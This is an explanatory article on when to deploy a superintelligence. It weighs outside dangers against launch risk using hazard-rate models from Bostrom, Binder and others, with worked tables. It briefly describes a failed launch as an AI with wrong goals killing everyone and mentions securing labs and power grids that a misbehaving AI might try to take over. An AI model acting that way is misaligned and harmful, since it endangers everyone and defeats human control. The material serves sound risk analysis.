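# When Rising Outside Risks Justify Deploying a Risky AI Sooner

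## The choice between launching now and waiting

The optimal timing of superintelligence is a problem in AI policy and applied ethics. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Deploying one could cause an irreversible catastrophe. If it worked as intended, it could also end many existing dangers, such as disease, war and engineered pandemics. Its developers or their governments must therefore decide when to deploy it and how large a chance of disaster to accept. Both decisions may change as the other dangers grow or recede.

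In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares the decision to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease, who can have bypass surgery or leave the condition alone. Without surgery, the patient might expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Surgery carries a much higher risk of dying during the operation, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient can also delay surgery in the hope that a more skilful surgeon becomes available, but still faces the daily risk while waiting.

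Each part of the surgical case corresponds to something in AI. The heart disease stands for everything that kills people or threatens civilisation before anyone deploys the AI. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from ageing, disease and other causes, and adds an existential risk (a risk of extinction or equally permanent ruin) that he expects to rise as other powerful technologies emerge. The operation stands for deployment, and death during surgery stands for an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals and kills everyone. The better surgeon stands for safety research. Both decisions also depend on how much risk someone will tolerate and how heavily they discount later years of life.

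Bostrom offers the comparison to heart surgery as a replacement for Russian roulette, which other writers had used to describe building such an AI. He objects that a roulette player can put the gun down and go home unharmed, while humanity has no risk-free option. His own analogy also differs from a launch in two ways. A heart patient consents to a risk to his own life, whereas a few people would decide to launch an AI that puts everyone at risk. And the surgeon did not cause the disease, but competition among AI developers may cause some of the danger that a launch is meant to reduce. Much of the disagreement about timing starts from these two differences.

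### Hazard rates and survival

Comparing a one-time risk with one that builds up day by day requires a common measure. Economists and actuaries use the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Suppose the hazard is 0.01, or 1 percent, a month. Over a year, the monthly hazards add up to 0.12. The survival probability, or the chance of getting through the whole year without a disaster, is $e^{-0.12}$, or about 0.89, which leaves about an 11 percent chance of disaster. This is slightly less than 12 percent because a disaster can strike in a later month only if none has struck before.

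In general, if $\lambda(t)$ is the hazard rate at time $t$, the probability of surviving until time $T$ is

$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right),$$

which reduces to $e^{-\lambda T}$ when the hazard stays constant. The difference between adding up and compounding matters more over longer periods. One percent a month for ten years adds up to 1.2, and the chance of disaster comes to about 70 percent. The conversion works backwards too: a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, however long or short the period. And because the formula allows the hazard to vary, it can handle a danger that triples for two years and then subsides.

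### State risk and launch risk

The untreated heart disease is an example of state risk, which accumulates for as long as someone stays in a dangerous condition. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives asteroid strikes and nuclear war as examples on the scale of civilisation. The danger of the operation spikes around a single event, which McAleese calls a step risk or transition risk. When the event is the deployment of an AI, the step risk is the launch risk, which is the chance that deploying the AI at a given date itself causes the catastrophe. McAleese takes the distinction between state and step risk from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The entry *State vs. step risk* on EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, also credits the book but notes a few earlier mentions.

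A state risk always gives some reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, because the danger accumulates. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay, since the total danger need not depend on how long the transition takes. The effect of waiting depends on how people use the time before the transition. McAleese expects delay to lower the launch risk, because researchers get longer to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but the state risk accumulates in the meantime. Delay may also leave humanity to go through other dangerous transitions without an AI's help, such as the arrival of advanced synthetic biology, so some of the outside risk may come in jumps.

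None of this establishes which risk is larger, and Bostrom's emphasis has changed. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his 2014 book, he then judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low relative to the step risk of AI, which was a big part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was undesirable. The notes also record his view that speed looks better to someone who cares only about people now alive, since they will die within the century unless advanced technology saves them. The 2026 paper adopts this narrower standpoint and leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so the change in emphasis doesn't prove that he changed his mind.

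### What "lowering the bar" means

Five quantities carry most of the argument.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the surgery case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ | background hazard | the hazard rate people face before anyone deploys the AI | the untreated disease |
| $\mu$ | residual hazard | the hazard rate that remains after a successful deployment | the ordinary dangers of a healthy life |
| $q$ | launch risk | the chance that deploying the AI at a given date causes the catastrophe | death on the operating table |
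| $k$ | rate of safety progress | the continuous yearly rate at which $q$ falls during a delay | how quickly surgery improves |
| $q^*$ | accepted risk | the highest launch risk at which launching now beats waiting | the worst odds at which to operate today |

"Lowering the bar" means accepting a lower standard of safety, which raises $q^*$, the highest risk at which a decision-maker will launch. For example, raising $q^*$ from 2 to 10 percent lowers the required chance of success from 98 to 90 percent.

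A calculation shows why the bar might depend on dangers unrelated to the AI. Suppose the launch risk today is 10 percent and safety research lowers it at a rate of $k = 0.1$, to about 9.05 percent after a year. Suppose also that the residual hazard is zero and the only aim is to survive. Launching today gives a 90 percent chance of survival. Waiting a year means surviving the year and then the launch, with probability $e^{-\lambda}(1 - 0.0905)$.

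With a 10 percent launch risk, launching today gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, waiting raises that chance to 90.9 percent, so waiting is better. If the hazard is 2 percent a year, waiting lowers it to 89.2 percent, so launching today is better. The AI and the pace of research are the same in both cases, but the higher hazard raises $q^*$, the launch risk below which launching today is better, from under 10 percent to over 10 percent.

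The original papers use different notation. Bostrom writes $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the hazards before and after launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ for quality-of-life weights. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), uses $\lambda$ for a danger that AI companies create by racing each other, which is nearly the opposite of a background hazard.

### What a single launch leaves out

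The calculation treats deployment as a single event on one date. Bostrom concedes that it may instead be a series of incremental advances and releases that businesses gradually absorb. He argues that the simplification preserves the structure of the trade-off. It largely does, but some of the quantities become harder to determine when deployment is gradual.

Bostrom's fuller models let the rate of safety progress vary instead of using a single constant $k$. They separate the years before the AI is technically ready from a deliberate pause afterwards, when researchers can study the actual system instead of its precursors. Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months of that pause, and slower gains later. He also adds safety tests, which make the best plan a policy rather than a fixed date. Under this policy, the developer launches early if the results are reassuring and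 keeps working if they are not.

Moving in stages also blurs the line between background hazard and launch risk. In Gan's model, a lab raises capability gradually. Each gain carries some step hazard, because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model, and each month of operating a model carries some state hazard. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state hazard without reducing step hazard unless safety research uses the extra time. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that capabilities already ahead of safety keep generating risk during a pause. In both accounts, part of the risk people face while waiting for full deployment comes from AI that companies are already running.

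A company may have built more capable AI than it has released. When Fudenberg and Koh add this gap to their model, they assume that internal capabilities produce profit and danger only after a lag, once the company deploys them. This assumption is convenient for studying rivalry, but it rules out an accident inside the lab, for which the relevant "launch" would be the first internal use. Staged release, unlike a single launch, lets the company stop partway. The value of that option depends on whether problems appear early, while people can still repair the damage.

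### Three positions

Bostrom argues that as the outside danger rises, the best launch date moves closer and a higher launch risk becomes acceptable. This is because more people die during each year of delay, while a year of safety research reduces the launch risk by no more than before. He cites a minimal timing model that Binder published in 2021, which rests on the same trade-off.

Others would wait, because nobody can undo a catastrophic launch and people can use the time to learn things they need to know before they choose. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, said in an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises. Gan points to theoretical work by economists such as Acemoglu and Lensman, who study how to adopt a technology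 while society is still learning about its harms.

The remaining position is that the "outside" danger is not really outside. If much of it comes from rival developers racing one another, then launching early to escape it is part of the same race, and the developers could reduce the danger by slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh formally model two such firms, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses how much each developer ignores the hazard it imposes on everyone else.

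A person can hold parts of more than one of these views. For example, Bostrom favors developing AI quickly but often recommends a short pause once it is ready, a plan he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### Why the question is live in 2026

Until recently, the launch date was mostly a topic for philosophers and forecasters. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework capable of slowing AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the petition's wording. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing, or deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Altman, Demis Hassabis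 and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that critics warned of government intervention that would mainly protect the incumbent firms.

Some proposals now include numbers. Gan cites one from the AI Futures Project that would cap the existential risk each leading company may incur, for example at 1 percent a month. A company that stayed exactly at that cap for a year would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time.

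The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) presents almost the same dilemma as the heart patient's. Amodei describes losing a father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and surviving a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but still asks for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later, argues that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

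## The case for accepting more risk as outside danger grows

The argument for accepting more launch risk is that greater outside danger makes a year's delay riskier without making that year's research more valuable. A delay that was only just worthwhile no longer is, so the decision-maker should deploy sooner, while the launch risk is still higher.

Someone who thinks that a launch today would probably kill everyone can accept this argument and still conclude that people should wait for decades. If outside danger falls, delay becomes less dangerous and the accepted risk from AI falls again. The argument does rule out a fixed safety standard, such as a rule that nobody may launch above a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, however high the outside danger. In a dangerous enough world, following such a rule makes people less likely to survive overall.

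Two simple models quantify this. Both hold the background hazard constant within each calculation, so "rising danger" means comparing a safer world with a more dangerous one. A hazard that changes during the wait requires a more complicated calculation.

### Maximising the chance of survival

In Binder's 2021 model, the only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and ends up with a working superintelligence. Before the launch, humanity faces a constant extinction hazard $\lambda$. A launch at time $t$ fails with probability $q(t)$ and kills everyone. If it succeeds, all danger ends for good. Humanity therefore has to survive until $t$ and then survive the launch, which happens with probability

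$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,(1 - q(t)).$$

The slope of this function shows whether waiting slightly longer would help:

$$P'(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\left[-q'(t) - \lambda(1 - q(t))\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the chance of success that further research adds, and it is positive as long as the launch risk is falling. The second is the chance of success that further exposure takes away. It includes the factor $1 - q$ because an earlier disaster costs humanity its future only if the launch would have worked. Waiting pays while the slope is positive, or in other words while

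$$\frac{-q'(t)}{1 - q(t)} > \lambda.$$

The left side is the proportional gain in launch safety, where safety is the chance of success, $1-q$. In Bostrom's summary of Binder's result, it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

Waiting is worthwhile if the background hazard $\lambda$ is lower than the proportional rate at which research raises the chance of success. That rate is different from $k$, the rate at which the *risk* falls. In the earlier example, with a launch risk of 10 percent and $k = 0.1$, a year of research raised the chance of success from 90 to nearly 91 percent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 percent. The background hazard would therefore have to be below about 1.1 percent a year, not 10 percent, to justify waiting.

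If the launch risk falls at a constant rate, so that $q(t) = q_0 e^{-kt}$, then $-q'(t) = kq$. The condition for waiting becomes $kq > \lambda(1-q)$, or $q(\lambda + k) > \lambda$. The accepted risk is therefore

$$q^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + k}.$$

It is better to wait while $q$ is above $q^*$ and to launch once it is at or below $q^*$. As research lowers $q$, $kq$ shrinks and $\lambda(1-q)$ grows, so the two can cross only once, and after that further waiting is never worthwhile. That might not be true if progress were uneven. If a breakthrough were due in three years, for example, it could make sense to wait for it through two years of almost no improvement.

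The following table shows the formula's results for $k = 0.1$. The last two columns use an assumed risk of 50 percent for a launch today.

| Background hazard per year | Accepted risk | Best wait from a 50% launch risk | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 17 years | 77% |
| 2% | 16.7% | 11 years | 67% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 4 years | 54% |
| 10% | 50.0% | none | 50% |

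When the hazard is much smaller than $k$, the accepted risk rises almost in proportion to the hazard. A tenfold increase in the hazard, from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, raises the accepted risk about ninefold and brings the launch forward by 22 years. At higher hazards the accepted risk rises more slowly, since it cannot exceed 100 percent.

With the same numbers, keeping a fixed standard as outside danger grows makes extinction more likely, even though the launch itself is safer. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year, but the developers insist on the 1 percent launch risk that was right for the safer world. They have to wait 39 years, and there is about a one-in-three chance that humanity dies out in that time. The overall chance of success is 67 percent, ten points lower than if they had launched after 17 years at a 9 percent risk.

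How much risk this justifies depends on the size of the background hazard. McAleese puts the combined state risk from nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics, asteroids and similar threats at about 0.003 percent a year, based on estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. By these estimates, a year of research removes about 300 times as much risk as a year of exposure adds. McAleese concludes that if those state risks were the only outside danger, humanity could delay for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk.

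McAleese thinks the best argument for speed is the danger from other technologies. Ord's estimates for the century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made risks and 1 in 50 for other man-made risks. Together they come to about 8 percent, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly over a hundred years, 8 percent is a hazard of about 0.08 percent a year, and with $k = 0.1$ Binder's formula gives an accepted risk of only 0.8 percent.

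On these estimates, Binder's model supports a strict standard. A 10 percent launch risk would be acceptable only if the background hazard reached 1.1 percent a year, which compounds to about a two-in-three chance of extinction within a century. Few people think the outside danger to humanity is that large, although a government that counted only threats to its own survival might use a similar figure.

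McAleese argues that developers should speed up if each year without superintelligence adds more than about 1 percent to the other risks. Binder's condition gives a somewhat higher cut-off at first. If a year's delay raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 percent, that is a proportional gain of 2 percent, so the outside hazard would have to exceed 2 percent a year to justify launching immediately. The cut-off falls towards 1 percent only as the launch risk approaches zero.

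### The 97 percent figure

Bostrom arrives at much higher numbers than Binder because his hazard is the chance that an individual dies from any cause, rather than the chance that humanity dies out. He aims to maximise the remaining life expectancy of people alive today, so he includes ordinary deaths from heart disease and cancer in the background hazard. Many people object on ethical grounds to weighing such deaths against extinction.

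His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Global life expectancy is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At about 0.07 percent a year, that gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. Launching increases life expectancy if

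$$(1 - q) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any launch risk below about 97 percent.

Part of this result survives without the extraordinary lifespans. If a successful launch added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the cut-off would be 33 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would be 67 percent. The general rule is

$$q < 1 - \frac{w_0\,\mu}{w_1\,\lambda},$$

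where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are quality-of-life weights for the years before and after a launch.

Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97 percent risk "acceptable". He meant only that, under the model's assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below that level. He also conceded that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to answer critics of AI who claim or imply that even a lower risk would shorten people's expected lives.

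The calculation has two limitations. First, it compares average years of life, so a 97 percent chance of immediate death with a 3 percent chance of 1,400 more years, which averages 42 years, counts as slightly better than a certain 40, though few people would take that bet with their own life. Second, it leaves out the option that most people who worry about AI favour, which is to launch later, when the risk is lower. Including that option sharply reduces the level of risk worth accepting.

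### Adding the option to wait

Bostrom's basic timing model keeps the goal of maximising life expectancy and lets the decision-maker choose the launch date. People face a constant mortality hazard $\lambda$ before the launch and a lower hazard $\mu$ after a successful one. A constant hazard of $\mu$ gives a life expectancy of $1/\mu$, so the expected remaining years of life with a launch at time $t$ are

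$$E(t) = \int_0^t e^{-\lambda s}\,ds + e^{-\lambda t}\,(1 - q(t))\,\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

The integral counts the years a person can expect to live before the launch. The other term multiplies the chance of still being alive at time $t$ by the chance that the launch works and by the life expectancy that follows. With the launch risk again falling at rate $k$, the slope is

$$E'(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\left[1 + \frac{kq - \lambda(1-q)}{\mu}\right].$$

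Setting this to zero and multiplying through by $\mu$ gives

$$\mu + kq = \lambda(1-q).$$

The right side is the cost of waiting: people who would have lived to enjoy a successful launch die first. On the left, $kq$ is the benefit of safer technology, as in Binder's model. The extra $\mu$ represents the ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait, which a failed launch would cut short. Solving for $q$ gives

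$$q^* = \frac{\lambda - \mu}{\lambda + k}.$$

When $\mu$ is zero, this is Binder's rule. The two models agree here because people who survive the launch face no further danger and can expect to live indefinitely. A few more years of ordinary life make no difference by comparison, so only the chance of reaching that indefinite life matters. When $\mu$ is above zero, the life people already have also matters, and the accepted risk is slightly lower.

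The best launch date follows directly. If today's launch risk $q_0$ is already at or below $q^*$, the best date is now. Otherwise it is the time the risk takes to fall that far:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{q_0}{q^*}.$$

Bostrom uses $\lambda = 1/40$, or 2.5 percent a year, and $\mu = 1/1400$. If safety research lowers the launch risk by 10 percent each year, the continuous rate is $k = -\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. The accepted risk is then

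$$q^* = \frac{0.025 - 0.0007}{0.025 + 0.105} \approx 19\%.$$

If mortality doubles to 5 percent a year and nothing else changes, the accepted risk rises to about 32 percent. Someone who starts from a launch risk of 50 percent should wait 4.3 years instead of 9.4. Someone who starts from 20 percent should launch immediately instead of waiting eight months.

Doubling everyone's chance of dying is a drastic change, however, and a realistic increase in catastrophic risk would have a smaller effect in Bostrom's model than in Binder's. Suppose a new weapon adds one percentage point a year to the chance that everyone dies. In Binder's model, with a starting hazard of 0.1 percent and $k = 0.1$, the accepted risk rises from 1 to 10 percent. In Bostrom's, it rises from about 19 to 24 percent, because people already face a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Counting ordinary deaths makes the accepted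 risk much higher to begin with, but less sensitive to new outside dangers.

The assumption that mortality stays constant at 2.5 percent a year also matters. It gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the first years of a delay, since most people die old. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites add up to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population. That rate is more relevant to a choice between launching this year and next, and it gives an accepted risk of about 6 percent. Doubling the rate gives about 12 percent. The accepted risk would rise as the people alive today grew older. The main claim, that more outside danger means a higher accepted risk, holds with either mortality figure, but the 19 percent looks about three times too high for a decision today.

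### Why very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch

The rate of safety progress affects the launch date in a less obvious way. The table below gives the waits Bostrom calculated with his original mortality figures, along with the accepted risk from the formula. For a 95 percent starting risk with 1 percent yearly progress, it shows a wait of 31.4 years instead of 14.3, which a reader found to be an error.

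| Yearly fall in launch risk | Accepted risk | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
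| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

In the column for a launch risk of 50 percent, the best choice is to launch at once if research lowers that risk by 1 percent a year or less, because research would take decades to make much difference and people would be dying all that time. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, the best choice is to launch in less than two years, because by then research has done nearly all it can. The longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes when the risk falls by roughly 7.6 percent a year, because research then achieves enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to do it.

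When progress is fast, people launch early at a risk of about 1 percent, but when it is slow, they launch early at a 50 percent risk of killing everyone because they don't expect the risk to fall. The 97 percent figure is the extreme case, in which research achieves nothing. Then $k$ is zero and the formula for the accepted risk becomes $1 - \mu/\lambda$, which is the cut-off for launching now or never. In this model, pessimism about safety research is a reason to launch sooner, unless the risk is so high that it is better never to launch.

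Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs to know $k$, but Gan, whose own timing condition is a version of Binder's and Bostrom's, points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Guesses differ enormously. McAleese's guess that risk falls by one percentage point a year, starting from 50 percent, implies a proportional fall of about 2 percent in the first year. At that rate, Bostrom's formula gives an accepted risk of about 54 percent. In Gan's main scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, a lab that put all its computing power into safety research could halve the danger from its models every 2.9 months. Gan measures that danger as a monthly hazard, which isn't quite the same as launch risk, but if launch risk fell that fast, the accepted risk would be below 1 percent. Disagreement about $k$ can therefore change the accepted risk far more than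 a doubling of the outside danger.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

In the basic model, a year of life in the 28th century counts as much as next year. The model also assumes that people would take any gamble with their lives that raised their life expectancy. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

He begins with a discount rate $\rho$, which reduces the value of each future year according to how far away it is. The accepted risk becomes

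$$q^* = \frac{\lambda - \mu}{\lambda + \rho + k}.$$

Most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries ahead, so discounting reduces it much more than it reduces the value of the next few decades of ordinary life. People therefore have less to gain from risking their lives on a launch now, and they should wait longer.

Next he allows life after the launch to be better as well as longer, which raises the accepted risk. With a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent yearly safety progress, the accepted risk is about 25 percent if life after the launch is twice as good and 32 percent if it is ten times as good, but it never passes 34 percent, however good that life becomes. Once life after the launch is good enough, improving it further doesn't change the decision, because the decision-maker already cares about almost nothing except the chance of reaching it, and rushing the launch lowers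 that chance.

A better life after the launch can also reverse the effect of discounting, so that a higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it. An impatient person who expects life to improve greatly wants the improvement soon. The reversal comes when life after the launch is more than about 1.2 times as good as it is now if progress is 10 percent a year, or about 3.4 times as good if progress is 1 percent a year. In Bostrom's tables for life that is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years when the risk starts at 50 percent and progress is 10 percent a year. It lengthens the wait from 21.9 to 31.4 years when the risk starts at 80 percent and progress is 1 percent a year.

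Finally, Bostrom adds risk aversion by giving extra years less value the more years a person already expects. Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, even though they would live just as long on average. He uses a typical estimate from health economics, under which twice as much life is worth only about 1.7 times as much, so a person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip.

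The table shows the effect of adding these changes in turn, starting from a launch risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. The waits and the first risk-averse figure for accepted risk come from Bostrom's tables. The other percentages follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Accepted risk | Accepted risk if mortality doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 9.4 years | 19% | 32% |
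| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | 27% |
| With life after launch also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 35% |
| With risk aversion as well | 8.4 years | 21% | 29% |

None of these changes moves the best date by more than about five years, and in every row the accepted risk is higher when mortality doubles. Raising risk aversion to the upper end of what Bostrom considers lengthens the last wait only from 8.4 to 9.0 years. The conclusion that more outside danger justifies more launch risk doesn't depend on a particular attitude to time or risk, although the percentages do.

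The best date also matters less than these precise figures suggest, because the loss from missing it can be small. A reader of Bostrom's paper considered a launch risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year. In the basic timing model, the best plan is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The reader then calculated that people willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years. By then, the launch risk would have dropped to about 6 percent, from about 19 percent at eight months.

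People who care even modestly about future generations could therefore reject Bostrom's launch date while accepting everything else in his model. But waiting uses up more of people's life expectancy as the outside danger grows. If mortality doubled, the same 11-year delay would use up about a third of it instead of a tenth.

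## Launch dates when the outside danger rises, peaks or falls

The formulas for accepted risk assume that the background hazard stays constant until launch. But it could jump when a dangerous technology spreads, peak during a war, or fall when a vaccine arrives. Anyone choosing a launch date then has to consider the hazard in every year of a possible wait, not just today's.

In Binder's model with a changing hazard, waiting from time $t$ to a later time $T$ is better if

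$$\int_t^T \lambda(s)\,ds < \ln\frac{1-q(T)}{1-q(t)}.$$

The left side is the total hazard over the whole wait, and the right side is the total gain in launch safety on the same logarithmic scale. The simpler rule, which compares today's launch risk with today's accepted risk, only shows whether a very short wait would help. The date it picks is therefore only a local best, better than the dates just before and after it but possibly worse than a date 20 years away. Gan likewise warns that, for pauses in AI development, a condition that holds at one date cannot show which of two distant dates is better.

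### A jump in year 10

This example uses Binder's model but does not come from Binder's published work. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today and falls at a rate of $k = 0.1$. The background hazard is 0.1 percent a year until year 10, when it jumps to 2 percent, perhaps because a new kind of weapon has spread.

Without the jump, the accepted risk $\lambda/(\lambda+k)$ is 1 percent. The launch risk takes 30 years to fall that far, and a launch in year 30 gives a 96 percent overall chance of success. With the jump, the accepted risk rises to 16.7 percent in year 10. The launch risk has fallen to 7.4 percent by then, so it is best to launch immediately. The table gives the overall chance of success for different launch years, including two cases where the hazard later returns to 0.1 percent.

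| Launch year | Launch risk | No jump | Permanent jump | Two dangerous years | Five dangerous years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 12.1% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 91.7% | **91.7%** | 91.7% | **91.7%** |
| 12 | 6.0% | 92.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 15 | 4.5% | 94.1% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 95.4% | 78.9% | 91.8% | 86.7% |
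| 30 | 1.0% | **96.1%** | 65.7% | **92.5%** | 87.4% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 95.7% | 54.1% | 92.2% | 87.1% |

The permanent jump in outside danger makes the best launch date 20 years earlier and raises the risk at launch from 1 to 7.4 percent. Keeping the original date would cut the chance of success from 92 to 66 percent.

The simple rule works well for a permanent jump in the hazard and requires no forecast. People who looked only at current values would wait ten years, see the hazard rise and launch, which is the best plan. It also works whenever the launch risk falls at a steady rate and the hazard never falls, because the first date at which the rule favours launching is then the best date overall.

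### Waiting out a temporary danger

The rule can give the wrong answer when the danger is going to fall. In year 10 it favours an immediate launch no matter how long the danger will last, because 7.4 percent is below 16.7 percent. But if the danger lasts only two years, waiting until year 30 gives a 92.5 percent chance of success, compared with 91.7 percent for launching immediately. In that case the chance of success peaks twice, first just as the danger begins and then, at a higher level, long after it has passed.

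The break-even length is the number of dangerous years at which the extra exposure cancels the gain from waiting. Between years 10 and 30, research lowers the launch risk from 7.4 to 1.0 percent, a gain of 0.066 on the logarithmic scale. Twenty years at the ordinary hazard offset 0.020 of that gain, leaving 0.046. Each dangerous year adds 0.019 of hazard beyond the ordinary amount, so the remaining gain offsets about 2.4 dangerous years. It is better to wait out a danger shorter than this and to launch at the start of a longer one. If people know the danger's length, launching partway through is never best, because the chance of success falls throughout the dangerous period.

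The 2.4-year figure depends on how risky the launch would be, and a riskier launch justifies waiting through a much longer period of danger. Suppose the hazard is already 2 percent today, while the launch risk is still 20 percent. Under the simple rule, people would launch in just under two years, with an 80 percent chance of success. If countermeasures will arrive within about nine years, they would do better to wait for them and launch in about year 30.

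Often nobody will know how long the danger will last. Suppose it lasts three years on average and has the same chance of ending each month, however long it has already lasted. If people knew it would last exactly three years, they would do best to launch at the start. When they don't know, the best plan is to wait about 15 months and launch if the danger continues. Waiting is better because the danger might end in that time, and if it doesn't, people can still launch at a lower risk than at the start.

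### Preparing for a foreseen rise

A launch that comes before a dangerous period can still be too early. In the example, launching in year 9 gives a 91.0 percent chance of success, slightly worse than launching in year 10. Both launches come before the dangerous years, so the choice between them depends only on the 0.1 percent hazard during year 9 and the safety that researchers would add that year, which is worth about 0.8 percentage points.

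This holds even if nobody knows when the jump will come. People who can launch as soon as it happens lose nothing by waiting, because the launch risk will be lower by then. A forecast of rising danger is therefore a reason to prepare to launch, but not to launch before the danger arrives.

The first of two exceptions is when preparation takes time. If developers begin preparing only after the jump and need a year, they launch in year 11 and the chance of success falls from 91.7 to 90.6 percent. If they need two years, it falls to 89.4 percent. They should begin early enough to finish by year 10, or stay prepared if they cannot predict the date of the jump. Staying prepared may also be risky, since somebody could steal a finished AI or it could cause harm inside the lab.

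The second exception is a shock that would destroy the ability to launch, such as a war that permanently wrecked chip factories and data centres. In Binder's model, the only success is survival with a working superintelligence, so losing the ability to build one is as bad as extinction. If such a war had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, on top of the usual 0.1 percent hazard, the effective hazard would be 1.1 percent. The accepted risk would then be about 10 percent, and the best launch date would move from year 30 to year 7. If people knew the date of the war, they would not need to launch until just before it.

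How much the start date matters depends on what people are deciding. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates the value of scientific research when a "time of perils", in which advanced technology makes catastrophe more likely, begins on a set date. At the danger level expected by superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), the return on science is almost the same whether the perils begin immediately or in 15 years. In another of the paper's estimates, the return is about 5 percent lower if they begin immediately. The danger level at which science breaks even is also about 17 percent higher if the perils start in 15 years rather than next year. These effects are much smaller than the 20-year shift in the launch example, which assumes that the launch ends the danger completely.

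### Two kinds of countermeasure

Societies can respond to danger in ways other than deploying a superintelligence. Some countermeasures lower the background hazard $\lambda$. Better vaccines and early detection of new pathogens, for example, would make an engineered pandemic less deadly. Others lower the launch risk $q$ by limiting the harm a badly behaved AI could do, for example by securing the laboratories and power grids it might try to take over.

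Once in place, the two kinds of countermeasure have opposite effects on the launch date. With $k = 0.1$, cutting the background hazard from 2 to 0.1 percent a year lowers the accepted risk from 16.7 to 1 percent, so people should wait longer. (This assumes that a successful launch would have removed the same danger. Otherwise the countermeasure changes the timing much less.) Halving the launch risk leaves the accepted risk at 16.7 percent but lets people reach it sooner. If a launch today carried a 30 percent risk, people would have to wait almost six years for research to bring it down to 16.7 percent. A countermeasure that halved the risk to 15 percent would let them launch now.

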